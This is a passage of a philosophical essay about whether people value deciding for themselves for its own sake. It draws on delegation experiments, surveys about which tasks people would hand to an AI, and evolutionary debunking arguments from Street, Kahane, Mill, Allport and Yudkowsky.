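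A principal who faces only a program can't be keeping the decision to avoid another person's choice or to have power over anyone. If she still pays to keep it, Ferreira and colleagues attribute the payment to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. They estimate the other two motives by subtraction.

| Motive | Calculation | France (points) | Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from another person's decision | Residual with a student agent minus residual with a program acting for a student | −1.1 | −12.1 |
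| Power over another person | Residual with a program acting for a student minus residual with a program alone | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance | Residual with a program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero, and in France it was worth about 90 euro cents a decision. Across all groups, 89 per cent of principals valued the delegation lotteries more than the control lotteries on average.

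If the wish to decide evolved as protection against domination, people should be more reluctant to give a decision to a person than to a program. The French students were about equally reluctant to give it to either, and the Japanese students valued keeping a decision from a person at about 19 points and from a program at about 41. But an anonymous student who meets the principal for one round is not much of a threat. Ferreira and colleagues also caution that power may matter more where it brings status. With only about 40 to 60 principals in each group in each country, they could easily have missed a modest wish for independence.

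They also did not measure self-reliance directly. They use the term for whatever makes people keep a decision instead of giving it to a program, and that could include a mistake in setting the minimum. They checked for one other motive, a dislike of leaving things to chance, and found no sign that it mattered.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) reached a different conclusion. In their experiment, as Ferreira and colleagues describe it, people stated how much they would pay to have their own choice count instead of another person's. They paid for independence from the other person, but not for power or for having more than one option. The results may differ because Neri and Rommeswinkel asked for the price before people had made their choice, while principals in the other experiments had already picked a project and an effort level. The residual may therefore include an attachment to a decision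 already made, much as the office workers who had picked their own lottery tickets asked a higher price for them.

The two explanations imply different reactions to a machine that offers to decide. If people mainly want freedom from other people's interference, they might not mind delegating to a machine that serves nobody else. If they want to carry out their own decisions, they would still mind, however harmless the machine is.

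### Pride

Self-reliance may be linked to pride. In *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* (Stolz, Müller-Pinzler and colleagues, 2020), people could win 20 cents per round in three tasks with coloured squares. They clicked on a grey square to start an automatic gamble, guessed which of two colours would win, or searched for the brightest square of one colour. The researchers fixed the chance of winning at 50 per cent in all three tasks, but people felt a little more in control when guessing than when gambling, and much more when searching. Winning in the search task also raised their pride more than their happiness.

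In a later study, people chose between a guessing task and a searching task, which paid varying amounts. Pride predicted how strongly they preferred to search, even when searching paid less. Both tasks involved a choice, so people who gave up money to search did so for a chance to succeed by their own skill, rather than to keep a decision.

If people keep decisions in order to feel proud, deciding is a means to pride, but one that delegating can't replace, because people don't feel proud of a success they think someone else achieved. Pride can rest on a false belief, as it did here, and anyone who learned the belief was false would lose the pride too.

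### Deciding in pairs

Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs act as principals. Each pair could talk in an online chat and had to agree on every answer. On average, pairs valued the decision right about as much as individuals did, at 17.6 per cent. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anyone had felt excluded or had given up. The residual averaged 8.6 per cent in the 21 pairs where nobody reported either, and 38.7 per cent in the other nine.

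The pairs that got on well still showed some of the residual. It was clearly above zero in six of the ten games, and with 21 pairs the experiment could have missed a small effect in the other four. These pairs also talked more before settling on a minimum, so one member may have pointed out when the other was asking too much of the agent. If so, up to half of the individual residual could be a mistake that a short conversation corrects. But the researchers did not assign pairs to agree or disagree. Strong attachment to their own decisions may have made some people harder to work with and so caused the conflict.

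### When people avoid choosing

The residual measures what people will pay to keep a decision after counting the burdens of deciding, so it can be negative. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017) reviews evidence that choosing becomes less attractive when it takes effort, involves losses or is upsetting. People sometimes toss a coin to avoid choosing. In one brain imaging study, leaving a default option in place activated a region that also responds to winning money. The evidence on losses is mixed, since participants in the shapes experiment kept their picks about as often when they could only lose.

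Sullivan-Toole and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which students shot aliens in a simple video game. They charged each weapon by tapping a key, and some weapons needed more taps than others. Sometimes players had no choice of weapon, sometimes they chose between two that needed about the same effort, and sometimes their choice gave them real control over the effort. The results suggested that people needed actual control to be motivated despite the effort, and that a choice between equally demanding weapons was not enough.

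This seems to conflict with the picture experiments, where people liked choosing even when it brought no benefit. One explanation is that picking a picture takes almost no effort, so even a slight liking for choice can affect what people do. In a more tiring task, the same liking may be too weak to notice.

People can value control for its own sake and still avoid some decisions, just as a woman can value her friend's company for its own sake and still stay at home when she is exhausted. But because people avoid some decisions, respecting someone's wish for control can't mean handing her every decision. A mother may want a doctor to choose between two painful treatments for her child and still want to be able to overrule him. In the delegation game, a principal can't take a decision back once she has delegated it.

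### What people keep from an AI

Wheeler and colleagues asked American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine tasks. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication. For mental health and emotional support, they wanted no AI involvement in 32 per cent of cases.

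Trust explained these preferences much better than worry that not doing the task oneself would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more desired automation, while each extra point of worry went with 0.08 points less. The small effect of worry remained after the researchers accounted for trust and expected savings. Worry about fulfilment is a loose measure of the desire for control, because someone may enjoy cooking and not care who picks the recipe, or want to pick the recipe and have someone else cook it.

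Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that people often want an AI to do the work while they keep the final say. One respondent wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked for this kind of review, approval or power to overrule, while 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration, which could leave the final decision with either the person or the AI. The researchers put this question only to people who wanted some automation, so the answers exclude those most determined to keep a task for themselves.

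The survey also can't provide a residual value for these decisions. It measured what people said they would pay to have an AI do a task, a median of $10 for a single use, but not what they would pay to keep doing the task themselves if the AI did it equally well.

In a 2025 study that Wheeler and colleagues describe, Shao and colleagues asked workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. This comes a little closer to a residual, because workers wanted involvement that the result did not seem to require. But workers who expect an AI system to replace them have a financial reason to want people involved.

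People may also give up judgement without deciding to. In another 2025 study that Wheeler and colleagues cite, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This correlation is self-reported, and a worker who trusts a good tool may be right to check it less. In earlier experiments, making people think before they accepted an AI system's advice reduced their overreliance on it, but they found this less convenient or satisfying. These findings fit the evidence that people avoid choosing when it takes effort.

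A person can therefore keep a decision right without using it much. If she approves every appointment an AI system suggests without reading the details, she has the authority to decide, and probably feels in control, but her approval changes nothing. In the delegation game, a principal who kept the decision had to choose a project and pay for the effort. Clicking "approve" takes almost no effort, so it is weaker evidence that a person cares about deciding.

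### What a residual can prove

We would expect a residual if people valued deciding for its own sake, but either the evolved bonus for choosing or the learned habit that could explain the picture experiments would also produce one.

The alien-shooting experiments offer some evidence that people can learn to like choosing in this way. A choice between equally demanding weapons did little to motivate players by itself, but it could become motivating through association with choices that gave them real control. If this can happen within one game, a lifetime of useful choices could easily make people willing to pay for a useless one. But some participants in the shapes experiment seem to have paid knowingly, which an unnoticed habit would not explain.

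The delegation experiments could not separate these possibilities, partly because principals did not learn their results until the end of the session. A better experiment would start with the same measurement, then have people play many more rounds and show them after each one what they would have earned by delegating. The residual should shrink if they had set their minimums too high by mistake or out of a habit that depended on rewards.

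An inherited bonus might survive this experience, so the experimenter would then tell each participant how much she had been paying to keep each decision, say 40 cents. She could keep paying or adopt a binding rule that had a program delegate whenever that would earn her more. Someone who kept decisions out of an impulse she did not endorse would adopt the rule, as people who overspend set up automatic transfers to savings. If a participant understood the cost and still refused the rule, that would be much better evidence that she valued deciding for its own sake. The experimenter would still have to ask whether she was paying out of pride.

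Adopting the rule is also a decision, which might itself satisfy her wish for control. To check this, the experimenter could impose the same rule on other people and ask what they would pay to remove it. If most people adopted the rule when given the choice but would pay to remove it when it was imposed, they would care little about making each decision themselves and a good deal about who decides when to delegate.

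## Whether an evolved origin discredits the belief that control is good

Suppose a participant in a delegation experiment learns that each decision she keeps costs her 40 cents, and she still refuses to let a program decide. She explains that deciding for herself is good in itself. A sceptic can accept that she means this and knows the price, but doubt that it is true. Perhaps she believes it only because of how humans evolved. The argument has three premises:

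1. Natural selection explains why people believe that deciding for oneself is good in itself.
2. This explanation works equally well whether or not the belief is true.
3. If the best explanation of a belief works equally well whether or not the belief is true, people's conviction is no evidence for it.

The conclusion is that the belief has no support unless something other than people's conviction supports it.

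Some arithmetic shows how this would undercut the belief. Suppose a woman starts out thinking it as likely as not that control is good in itself. She then considers how strongly people feel that it is. She thinks there would be an 80 per cent chance of their feeling this way if control were good in itself, and a 20 per cent chance if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her confidence should rise to

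(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If she then learns that selection made the feeling 80 per cent likely whether or not control is good, her confidence should go back to 0.5 but no lower, because she has learned nothing that counts against the value of control.

### Street, Joyce and the hedonists

The broadest version of the argument comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against the view that some things have stance-independent value, meaning value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection greatly shaped what people value, so anyone who holds this view has to explain how selection relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. If there is a relation, the obvious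 one is that ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable left more descendants, but Street thinks this explanation is bad science.

Richard Joyce, who told the story of the Napoleon pill, reached a narrower conclusion in 2006. Kahane (2011) reports in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that Joyce thinks evolution leaves us with no grounds for our moral beliefs, though we may have practical reasons to keep using them as a fiction. Joyce's argument applies only to claims that are supposed to bind people regardless of what they want. "Everyone must respect your choices" is such a claim, but "deciding for yourself is good for you" need not be.

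Hedonists have used similar arguments against goods closely related to control. They believe that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. The standard objection uses Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

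Crisp (2003), in a workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, suggests an origin for this wish. Hunter-gatherers who achieved more probably got more food and esteem, so people may have come to value achievement because it brought these benefits. His 2006 book repeats the argument, but in it, as Fletcher (2007) notes in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, Crisp concedes that this story alone is not enough to debunk achievement. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, adds that refusing the experience machine shows only that people care about more than their experiences, not that anything more is good for them. He traces such concerns to the happiness they have usually brought.

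Achievement differs from control, since a person can make a decision and fail to carry it out. But both matter only if it matters who brings something about, and in the draft Crisp also questions whether it does.

### Whether selection explains the belief

The experiments on choice only partly support the first premise. Several species seem to prefer having a choice, but nobody has shown that they inherit this preference, and a pigeon that pecks one key rather than another has no belief about what is good in itself.

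Street also thinks that people inherit simpler tendencies rather than such beliefs. Selection favoured tendencies like a bird's urge to feed its young, and these influenced the judgements people made once they could reflect. She suggests that if humans had evolved more like social insects, they might care a great deal about the community and very little about their own survival. Such creatures might see little or no value in making their own decisions.

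Kahane requires more, namely that selection explain a belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that would have led people to the truth. A partial explanation is not enough to discredit a belief, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

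Kahane also discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's painful skin disease caused his views on alienation. Even if it did, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had good reason to believe, or he may have found good reasons later. Similarly, a woman could inherit a liking for choice and later come to think that choice matters by reading about slavery or watching her sister live under a domineering husband.

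Sceptics don't need to settle whether people inherit or learn their liking for choice. Kahane thinks that an evolutionary version of the argument needs innate dispositions, but Street points out that the same dilemma arises for any other influence that is extensive enough and is best explained without reference to the truth about value. A lifetime in which choosing usually brought better food and company would also make people think well of choosing, whether or not it was good in itself. The first premise could therefore be about either selection or learning from rewards, though it would still be false of anyone who reached the belief by good reasoning.

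### Useful whether or not it is good in itself

Someone could reject the second premise by claiming that selection favoured creatures who recognised what was truly valuable. Street calls this the tracking account. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which valuing something is a little like pulling one's hand away from a hot surface. Both connect a situation to a response, and the connection spreads if the response helps creatures to reproduce. She thinks this account is simpler and clearer, and that it better explains why people value some things and not others.

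This argument works well for control. In the earlier example of the two food patches, a liking for choice could spread because animals that chose for themselves ate more often. Whether choosing was also good in itself made no difference to how often they ate. Beliefs about boulders differ in this respect, as Sinclair pointed out.

But the same explanation requires control to have been useful. It therefore gives some support to the belief that deciding for oneself is usually a good way to get other things, at least in conditions like those in which the liking for control evolved.

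Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a belief that has this kind of history. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, distinguishes three complaints. One is that people would have held the belief even if it were false. This complaint is hard to apply to the belief that control is good. Many philosophers think that whatever is good in itself could not have failed to be good, and if they are right, it makes little sense to ask what people would have believed if control were not good. The same difficulty affects the probabilities in the arithmetic above.

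A second complaint is that people could easily have evolved to believe something else. If our ancestors had lived in groups that killed anyone who was slow to obey the leader, we might now think obedience was good in itself. The third complaint, which Street's argument mainly relies on, is that we can explain the belief that control is good without mentioning any facts about value.

### Pleasure and relief evolved too

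Most people who want to debunk the value of control do not want to debunk all values. On the substitution claim, people really want relief, and hedonists think pleasure is what is really good. But valuing relief and pleasure has an evolutionary explanation too. Fletcher points out that early humans who felt pleasure and pain strongly would have been better at doing what helped them and avoiding what harmed them. Selection therefore explains the value people place on pleasure at least as well as the value they place on achievement.

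If an evolved origin discredits a value, this is a bigger problem for hedonists, who value relief from pain, than for people who value control. Hardly anyone doubts that people inherit a dislike of pain, but it is unclear whether they inherit a liking for choice.

Kahane argues that this problem is general and that sceptics cannot escape it by moving to a broader value. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, so if he counts any, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Similarly, if selection discredits our concern for the people close to us, it also discredits the impartial concern we reach by extending that concern to everyone.

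Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, think that an evolutionary argument undermines the principle of self-interest but not the principle of impartial concern. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, is also sympathetic to hedonism but argues that the two principles are equally open to debunking.

Selection probably does not explain all values equally well. Kahane notes that values differ considerably between and within cultures, and suggests that people may only need to lower their confidence in each value in proportion to evolution's influence on it. Suppose, in the earlier arithmetic, that the woman would be 80 per cent likely to feel that control is good if it were good, and 60 per cent likely if it were not. Her confidence would then be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, instead of 0.5.

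Even so, Kahane expects that if such arguments work at all, they will undermine many of our most basic values. Someone who accepted this would have no reason to trade control for comfort. If an algorithm offered her a better result, she would have to ask whether she had any reason to think it was good.

### Direct acquaintance with pleasure and pain

Hedonists need a reason to treat pleasure differently from control. In his draft, Crisp suggests that the value of pleasure depends less on culture and on other people's opinions. All human beings have sought pleasure, but some cultures have placed little value on individuality. This may help answer the charge that the value of pleasure is a social convention, but not the charge that it evolved, because a value that selection strongly favoured should be found everywhere. The contrast with control is also not very sharp if young children in diverse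 cultures want to decide things for themselves.

A better reply is that people are directly acquainted with pleasure and pain. Someone who burns her hand doesn't have to infer from a theory or from other people's reactions that the pain is bad. In *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, Katz finds it hard to see how a person could be projecting badness onto her pain, because the pain is itself her own experience.

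Katz also offers an evolutionary story that supports hedonism. Pleasure and suffering reliably reflect how well an animal's body is doing, and young mammals survive by showing these states to their caregivers. If a brain state, the feeling and its value are the same thing described in three ways, a creature that detects the state also detects its value. Katz admits that he may only be replacing one evolutionary just-so story with another.

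The hedonist is right that people are not directly aware of control in the way they are of pleasure. Someone who wrongly thinks she can stop a noise may feel just as safe as someone who really can, so neither of them can be directly aware of having actual control.

Street argues that being directly acquainted with pain does not make its badness independent of our attitudes. She asks whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it is not, a patient could take a drug that made him enjoy the sensation of his broken leg, and it seems wrong to insist that the sensation itself would still give him a reason to stop it. If disliking it is part of what makes it a pain, then its badness depends on his attitude. Katz's view suggests a reply, since he thinks the liking involved in pleasure may just be the pleasure itself. Whether pain is bad independently of our attitudes may therefore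 depend on whether disliking it is part of the feeling or a response to it.

*Out Of Their Depth?* raises a related problem by separating the wish for a pain to stop from the judgement that it is bad. If the judgement follows from the wish, any doubt that evolution casts on the wish extends to the judgement, and selection plainly shaped the wish. If it does not follow, a strong wish for the pain to stop doesn't establish that the pain is bad. Pianalto (2009), in *Against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, goes further and argues that pleasure is not good in itself because it evolved as a signal of other goods. On that view, someone who wants pleasure for its own sake wants the signal rather than the goods it indicates.

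The reply from acquaintance may well succeed for severe pain, because severe pain is so obviously bad to the person who has it. But her awareness that pain is bad does not show that nothing else is. To conclude that control has no value of its own, a hedonist must also claim that only feelings can be good or bad in themselves for a person, and people who refuse the experience machine deny that claim.

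### A third fact behind the belief

The third-factor reply to debunking arguments accepts that facts about value did not cause our beliefs about value, but proposes that some third fact explains why the two match. Similarly, two clocks can agree without affecting each other because someone set both by the same radio signal. David Enoch gave an influential version of the reply in 2010. Suppose that survival is generally good. Since selection pushed our ancestors to value what helped them survive, many of their values would then have been roughly right, and not by luck.

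This version of the reply proves too little about control. If survival is good and control helps people survive, then control is good as a means to survival, but the belief that needs defending is that control is good in itself.

A defender could choose a different third fact, that humans can weigh reasons and form plans. Perhaps it is good in itself for a creature with these abilities to use them in running its own life. The same abilities made it useful for our ancestors to decide for themselves, so selection favored those who liked doing so. The belief that control is good would then match the truth because both depend on the same abilities.

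This reaches the right conclusion, but only by assuming that it is good for creatures like us to run our own lives, which is close to what the sceptic doubts. Creatures that had evolved to count blades of grass could defend counting in the same way, by assuming that it is good for creatures like them to count.

Defenders reply that we cannot check any basic source of belief without assuming something. For example, nobody can show that her senses are reliable without using them. But McKay points out that a woman who learns she is colour-blind cannot restore her trust in her colour vision by looking at the wall again. Similarly, if the sceptic has given someone a good reason to doubt her sense of what is valuable, she needs a reason to believe that control is good that does not depend on that sense. If she already has one, the third-factor reply can explain why evolution would have led her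 to the same belief.

### Other support for the belief

People can reason well about advanced mathematics, which was no use to their ancestors. William FitzPatrick, whose view McKay discusses, argues that people can likewise reflect on morality independently of evolution's influence. McKay answers that reflection has to start from some sense of what counts as a good reason, and that evolution shaped this sense too. A scientist cannot make bad data accurate by thinking carefully about it. Street makes the same point about testing some values against others.

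This is a serious problem for the belief that control is good in itself. Kahane thinks debunking matters most for such beliefs, because people usually have only intuition to support them. But there are at least two ways to argue that control is important without starting from the feeling that it is good.

One way to defend the belief that control is good is to show that control is part of something else that is good. *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* distinguishes autonomy (governing one's own life) as a means to well-being from autonomy as a component of well-being. A woman who hires someone to write her novel may get a better book, but she has not achieved what she would have by writing it. If achievement is good in itself, at least some control is a component of that good, and a better result cannot replace it. This argument requires defending the value of achievement,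 which Crisp also tried to debunk. It also doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, where the outcome was random and there was nothing to achieve.

The other is to show that control is a means that nothing else can replace. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* argues that autonomy is not good in itself, but that people can be effective agents only through their own choices. A doctor cannot make a competent patient a more effective agent by forcing treatment on her, even if her own choice would have limited her agency, and he may do her serious psychological harm. This kind of argument could protect most important decisions from interference while accepting that control is valuable only as a means. It gives less reason to object when someone freely asks another person to decide for them.

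### A disaster of one's own making

The philosopher Jukka Varelius also argues against the intrinsic value of autonomy, but without appealing to evolution. Defenders of autonomy often claim that people would refuse to hand over important decisions even to someone who would decide better, and conclude that people value autonomy for its own sake. Varelius describes a woman who badly wants a good marriage and a satisfying career but keeps failing to find either. She knows that experts have a better record of choosing partners and jobs than people choosing for themselves. He thinks she would be glad to let the experts choose for her.

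If she refused the experts' help and ended up divorced, depressed and drinking, she could tell a friend that at least the disaster was her own doing. Varelius thinks we could only take this as a bitter joke. He also thinks that people who refuse such help usually doubt that the experts know them well enough, or are attached to their current partner or job.

Distrust plausibly explains reluctance about marriage. It explains less in the shapes experiment, where people could see the algorithm's success rate, although much less was at stake there. Varelius's example counts against the claim that people would keep their important decisions whatever the consequences. But autonomy could be good in itself and still not be worth a ruined life. A fairer test would compare two equally miserable lives, one that the woman chose and one that the experts chose for her.

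Some people would find the second life worse, and others would suffer more from blaming themselves. Varelius thinks that bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own. Even if he is right, control could still be valuable when things go well. For example, having chosen her own career might make a woman's life better if she succeeds, without consoling her if she fails. In a draft, Crisp describes a novelist and scientist who lives autonomously but takes no pleasure in anything, and he asks whether her life has any value for her. A reader could doubt that it does and still think that autonomy improves happier lives.

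Varelius also argues that delegating need not reduce a person's autonomy. A patient who agrees to surgery doesn't choose each cut, but she is still in charge of what happens to her if she consented freely and could have refused. This fits the evidence that many people care more about being able to step in than about making every choice. They may value having the final say over who decides, and the woman who invites the experts to choose for her keeps that final say as long as she can dismiss them.

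Sceptics about control may do better with this argument than with the evolutionary one. It gives a reason to doubt that control is good in itself, and that reason does not apply equally to relief from pain. Few people would think it a joke if the woman said she was glad to be free of pain.

### The kind of value at stake

The evolutionary argument assumes that beliefs about value are true or false, and that their truth does not depend on our attitudes. Kahane points out that debunkers often overlook the second assumption. If value depends on what people care about, there is no independent truth from which evolution could have led us astray. Someone could then defend her belief that control is good by changing her view of what value is, even if she learned nothing new about control or evolution.

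The argument also assumes that the value of control is not itself a natural fact that helped to shape our beliefs. Suppose that the goodness of deciding for oneself is the healthy use of certain abilities, and that our ancestors valued deciding because using those abilities helped them. The evolutionary explanation may then already include that goodness under another name, just as an explanation that mentions water includes H₂O. Street argues that her dilemma also threatens views of this kind if they make value independent of all our attitudes. A defender would still have to show that this natural fact is the goodness of control and not merely its usefulness.

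Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes. On the version she sketches, something is a reason for a person if she would still judge it to be one after testing her values against each other and the facts. On this view, the participant who keeps paying 40 cents is mistaken if she would give up her belief after thinking it through. But if she knows the cost and the evolutionary story and would still hold the belief after reflection, then deciding for herself really is good for her. Another participant who decided on reflection that she only wanted the money would also be right about herself.

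Katz objects that, on views based on desire, someone so depressed that treatment would serve none of his desires has no reason to accept it. Street's view faces the same problem with a woman who grew up under such strict control that she no longer wants any say in her own life. If reflection would not revive that wish, the view implies that lacking control is not bad in itself for her. Anyone who thinks she is still missing something good has to believe that control has stance-independent value, which is the belief the evolutionary argument threatens.

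## Money, sweetness and other desires that began as means

If value depends on what people care about, the history of the desire for control can't show that anyone is wrong about an independent truth. A sceptic may still think the history matters, but his argument assumes that a desire that began as a means has to remain one. He argues that people came to want to make their own decisions because doing so brought them food, safety and better results, so someone who can now get all of these from a good delegate has no reason to want to decide.

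### Desires that outlive their first purpose

John Stuart Mill (1863), in *Utilitarianism*, argued that many desires begin as means and become ends. His main example is money, which he thought was originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, because its only worth is what it will buy. But people come to want money for itself, and some want it more and more as they lose interest in spending it. Mill explains the love of power and fame in much the same way, since both help people get almost everything else they want. A wish to decide for oneself could develop in the same way in someone whose own decisions have usually turned out well.

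Mill believed that only happiness is desirable as an end, but he did not consider these desires mistakes, because he thought money or power could become part of a person's happiness. He also thought life would be poor if people could enjoy only what they originally wanted. He accepted such desires up to the point where they do more harm than good to the general happiness. A woman who pays to pick her own coloured shapes is well within this limit, but a father who insists on choosing his daughter's treatment when her doctor knows better may not be.

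In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore argues that Mill contradicts himself by saying that people desire only pleasure while admitting that they desire money for itself. Calling money a part of happiness doesn't make clear what the miser wants. Mill claims that people want each part of happiness for its own sake, but also that nobody would love virtue for itself if having it gave no pleasure and lacking it no pain. A disconnected button would satisfy a woman who wants control only because she enjoys thinking she has it, but not a woman for whom control itself has become part of happiness. Mill shows how a means could become an end, but he leaves open whether that end is control or the feeling of having it.

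The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) similarly argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. In one of his examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker. In another, a craftsman can't bring himself to do shoddy work even when his high standards lose him money. Allport also cited experiments in which rats kept using a long path to a goal for a time after learning a shorter one. Other rats had a sticky coating put on their ears and were still cleaning them often a month later, although a microscope showed no irritation.

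Another psychologist, William McDougall, had objected to an earlier version of this theory. If means could turn into ends, he thought, people should feel a growing urge to walk or get dressed as they got better at it. Allport replied that people are driven by skills they are still learning and tasks they have not finished. A learner is eager to drive until driving becomes automatic, but nobody finishes with art, science or love. This could explain why people go on wanting to run their own lives, but not why people in the picture experiments still liked to choose when one picture always paid and the other never did, since that left them nothing to master.

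Allport also thought that discovering where a motive came from often fails to remove it. He mentions the writer William Leonard, who traced his phobia to a fright from a locomotive and would have been glad to lose it, but got no relief from knowing its origin. Allport's list of motives that outlive their origins includes phobias and a prisoner's love of his shackles, as well as craftsmanship and a mother's love. We therefore have no reason to keep or drop a desire just because it has outlived its purpose.

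### What selection favoured and what people want

The banker once went to sea in order to eat, but an evolved desire may never have been a means to anything for the person who has it. Nobody wanted sugar in order to have more descendants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, explains the difference in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat found more of the calories they needed and had more children, until almost everyone shared the liking. People now act on it whether or not it helps them reproduce. Yudkowsky compares this to a screwdriver, which is designed to turn screws but can be used by a child as a chisel. The purpose was in the designer's mind and is not a property of the screwdriver.

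*Thou Art Godshatter* suggests why selection did not simply make animals want descendants. An animal without human reasoning could not work out that eating fat now would help it survive the winter, but it could like the taste of fat and learn where to find more.

There are therefore two questions about the purpose of the desire for control. The first is what it did for people's ancestors, such as keeping them safe or helping them learn. The second is what a person hopes to get by deciding, which may be nothing more than making the decision herself. A sceptic who tells her that she really wants safety, because the desire evolved to keep people safe, has answered only the first question.

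In *Human Grief*, Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989) asked people to compare how much parents would grieve for children who died at different ages, then compared the answers with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. Yudkowsky's post *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* gives the correlations as 0.64 with figures for modern Canadians and 0.92 with those for the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people in southern Africa. If parents grieved because they were unconsciously counting lost grandchildren, the Canadian respondents' answers should have matched the Canadian figures more closely. Yudkowsky concludes that parents love their children for their own sake, even though that love evolved because it helped spread their ancestors' genes.

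The study is weaker evidence than its high correlation suggests. It measured imagined grief, and any two curves that rise through childhood and then fall will match fairly well. But his conclusion is plausible without the study, since few people would expect a mother to stop grieving for her son if she learned that he had been infertile.

In *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary*, Yudkowsky proposes a way to tell such desires apart from strategies. Someone who has worked out that something is useful should reconsider when circumstances change, but an inherited disposition persists. A woman who wears a coat only to keep warm takes it off indoors. Similarly, if people wanted to make their own decisions only to get good results, they should lose interest in deciding as their delegates improved.

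One reader of the post objected that many motives are mixed. Fear of heights is partly inherited, but it also depends on how dangerous a cliff looks and whether a person has been hurt in a fall. The desire for control seems to be mixed too, since people delegate more readily to an AI agent they trust but often keep picking shapes themselves when an algorithm would do better.

### Sugar, children and control

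An evolved desire can lead people into serious mistakes. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes evolved values as substitutes for natural selection that usually steer an animal towards what helps it survive. They sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a fruit that tastes sweet but is poisonous. Heylighen also traces the desire to dominate others to competition for resources. This differs from the wish to run one's own life, and the delegation experiments in France and Japan found no clear sign that people held on to decisions for the sake of power.

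Many people would weaken their taste for sugar if they could. Yudkowsky likes chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and he would accept a change to either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. If chocolate were harmless, he would no longer have this reason to change his taste, though its evolutionary history would be the same. A smoker may want to lose a craving for cigarettes that never helped any of her ancestors. In both cases, the reason to get rid of the craving is the harm it does, not its origin.

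Harm alone doesn't explain why people would keep their love for their children, because that love can harm them badly too. Allport describes a mother who at first looks after her child only because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism. She comes to love him, and sticks by him even if he turns to crime and drains her resources. If someone offered her a pill that would end her love and leave her cheerful and better off, she would probably refuse, because she would see taking it as abandoning her son.

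The difference is that the mother endorses her love. She knows how it arose and what she gives up for it, and she still wants to have it and act on it. People often stop endorsing a desire when it defeats their other aims, but they don't have to, and she thinks her other aims should give way to her love.

A similar pill could remove a woman's desire for control and leave her content to let a loyal, more competent delegate decide for her. She might refuse it only because the delegate could later become careless or disloyal, so suppose the pill would wear off as soon as that happened. Many people might accept a pill that covered picking shapes or choosing insurance, but refuse one that covered whom to marry or whether to have children. If so, the desire for control is like a taste for sugar in some parts of life and like parental love in others. This is a guess about what people would do, but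 it shows why a single verdict on the desire may not fit every decision.

Endorsement can also mislead, because a person decides whether to take the pill while she still has the desire, and the desire may influence her judgement. The prisoner who has come to love his shackles would refuse a pill that made him hate them. People who think value depends on what we want therefore need a way to tell whether someone would still endorse a desire once she had fully taken in the facts.

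### Brandt's test

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate moments, a process Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is irrational if this process would extinguish it, and rational otherwise.

The test draws on the psychology of conditioning, in which an association weakens when experience stops supporting it. A woman whose parents punished her for playing may still feel uneasy whenever she relaxes. If she reminds herself each time that nobody will punish her now, the unease may gradually fade.

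Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a man appalled at the thought of leaving Harvard. Velleman thinks this aversion may be the sort of attitude the therapy would extinguish. Brandt thinks that if the man found that his basic reason for staying was irrational, his practical problem would be solved.

Suppose a woman keeps picking her own shapes even though a free algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time. She loses £4 a round on average, or £400 over 100 rounds. Before each round, she pictures the £400 and what she could buy with it. She goes over the algorithm's record and reminds herself that it gains nothing by picking badly. The chance that it is disloyal is far below her own error rate, the limit for safe delegation in the food patch example. She also considers that she may like choosing only because choosing was useful in the past.

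A fair test would include facts against delegating, such as what it is like to watch someone else decide and which skills she might lose. If she pictured only the algorithm's advantages, she would learn only how persuasive that side of the case was.

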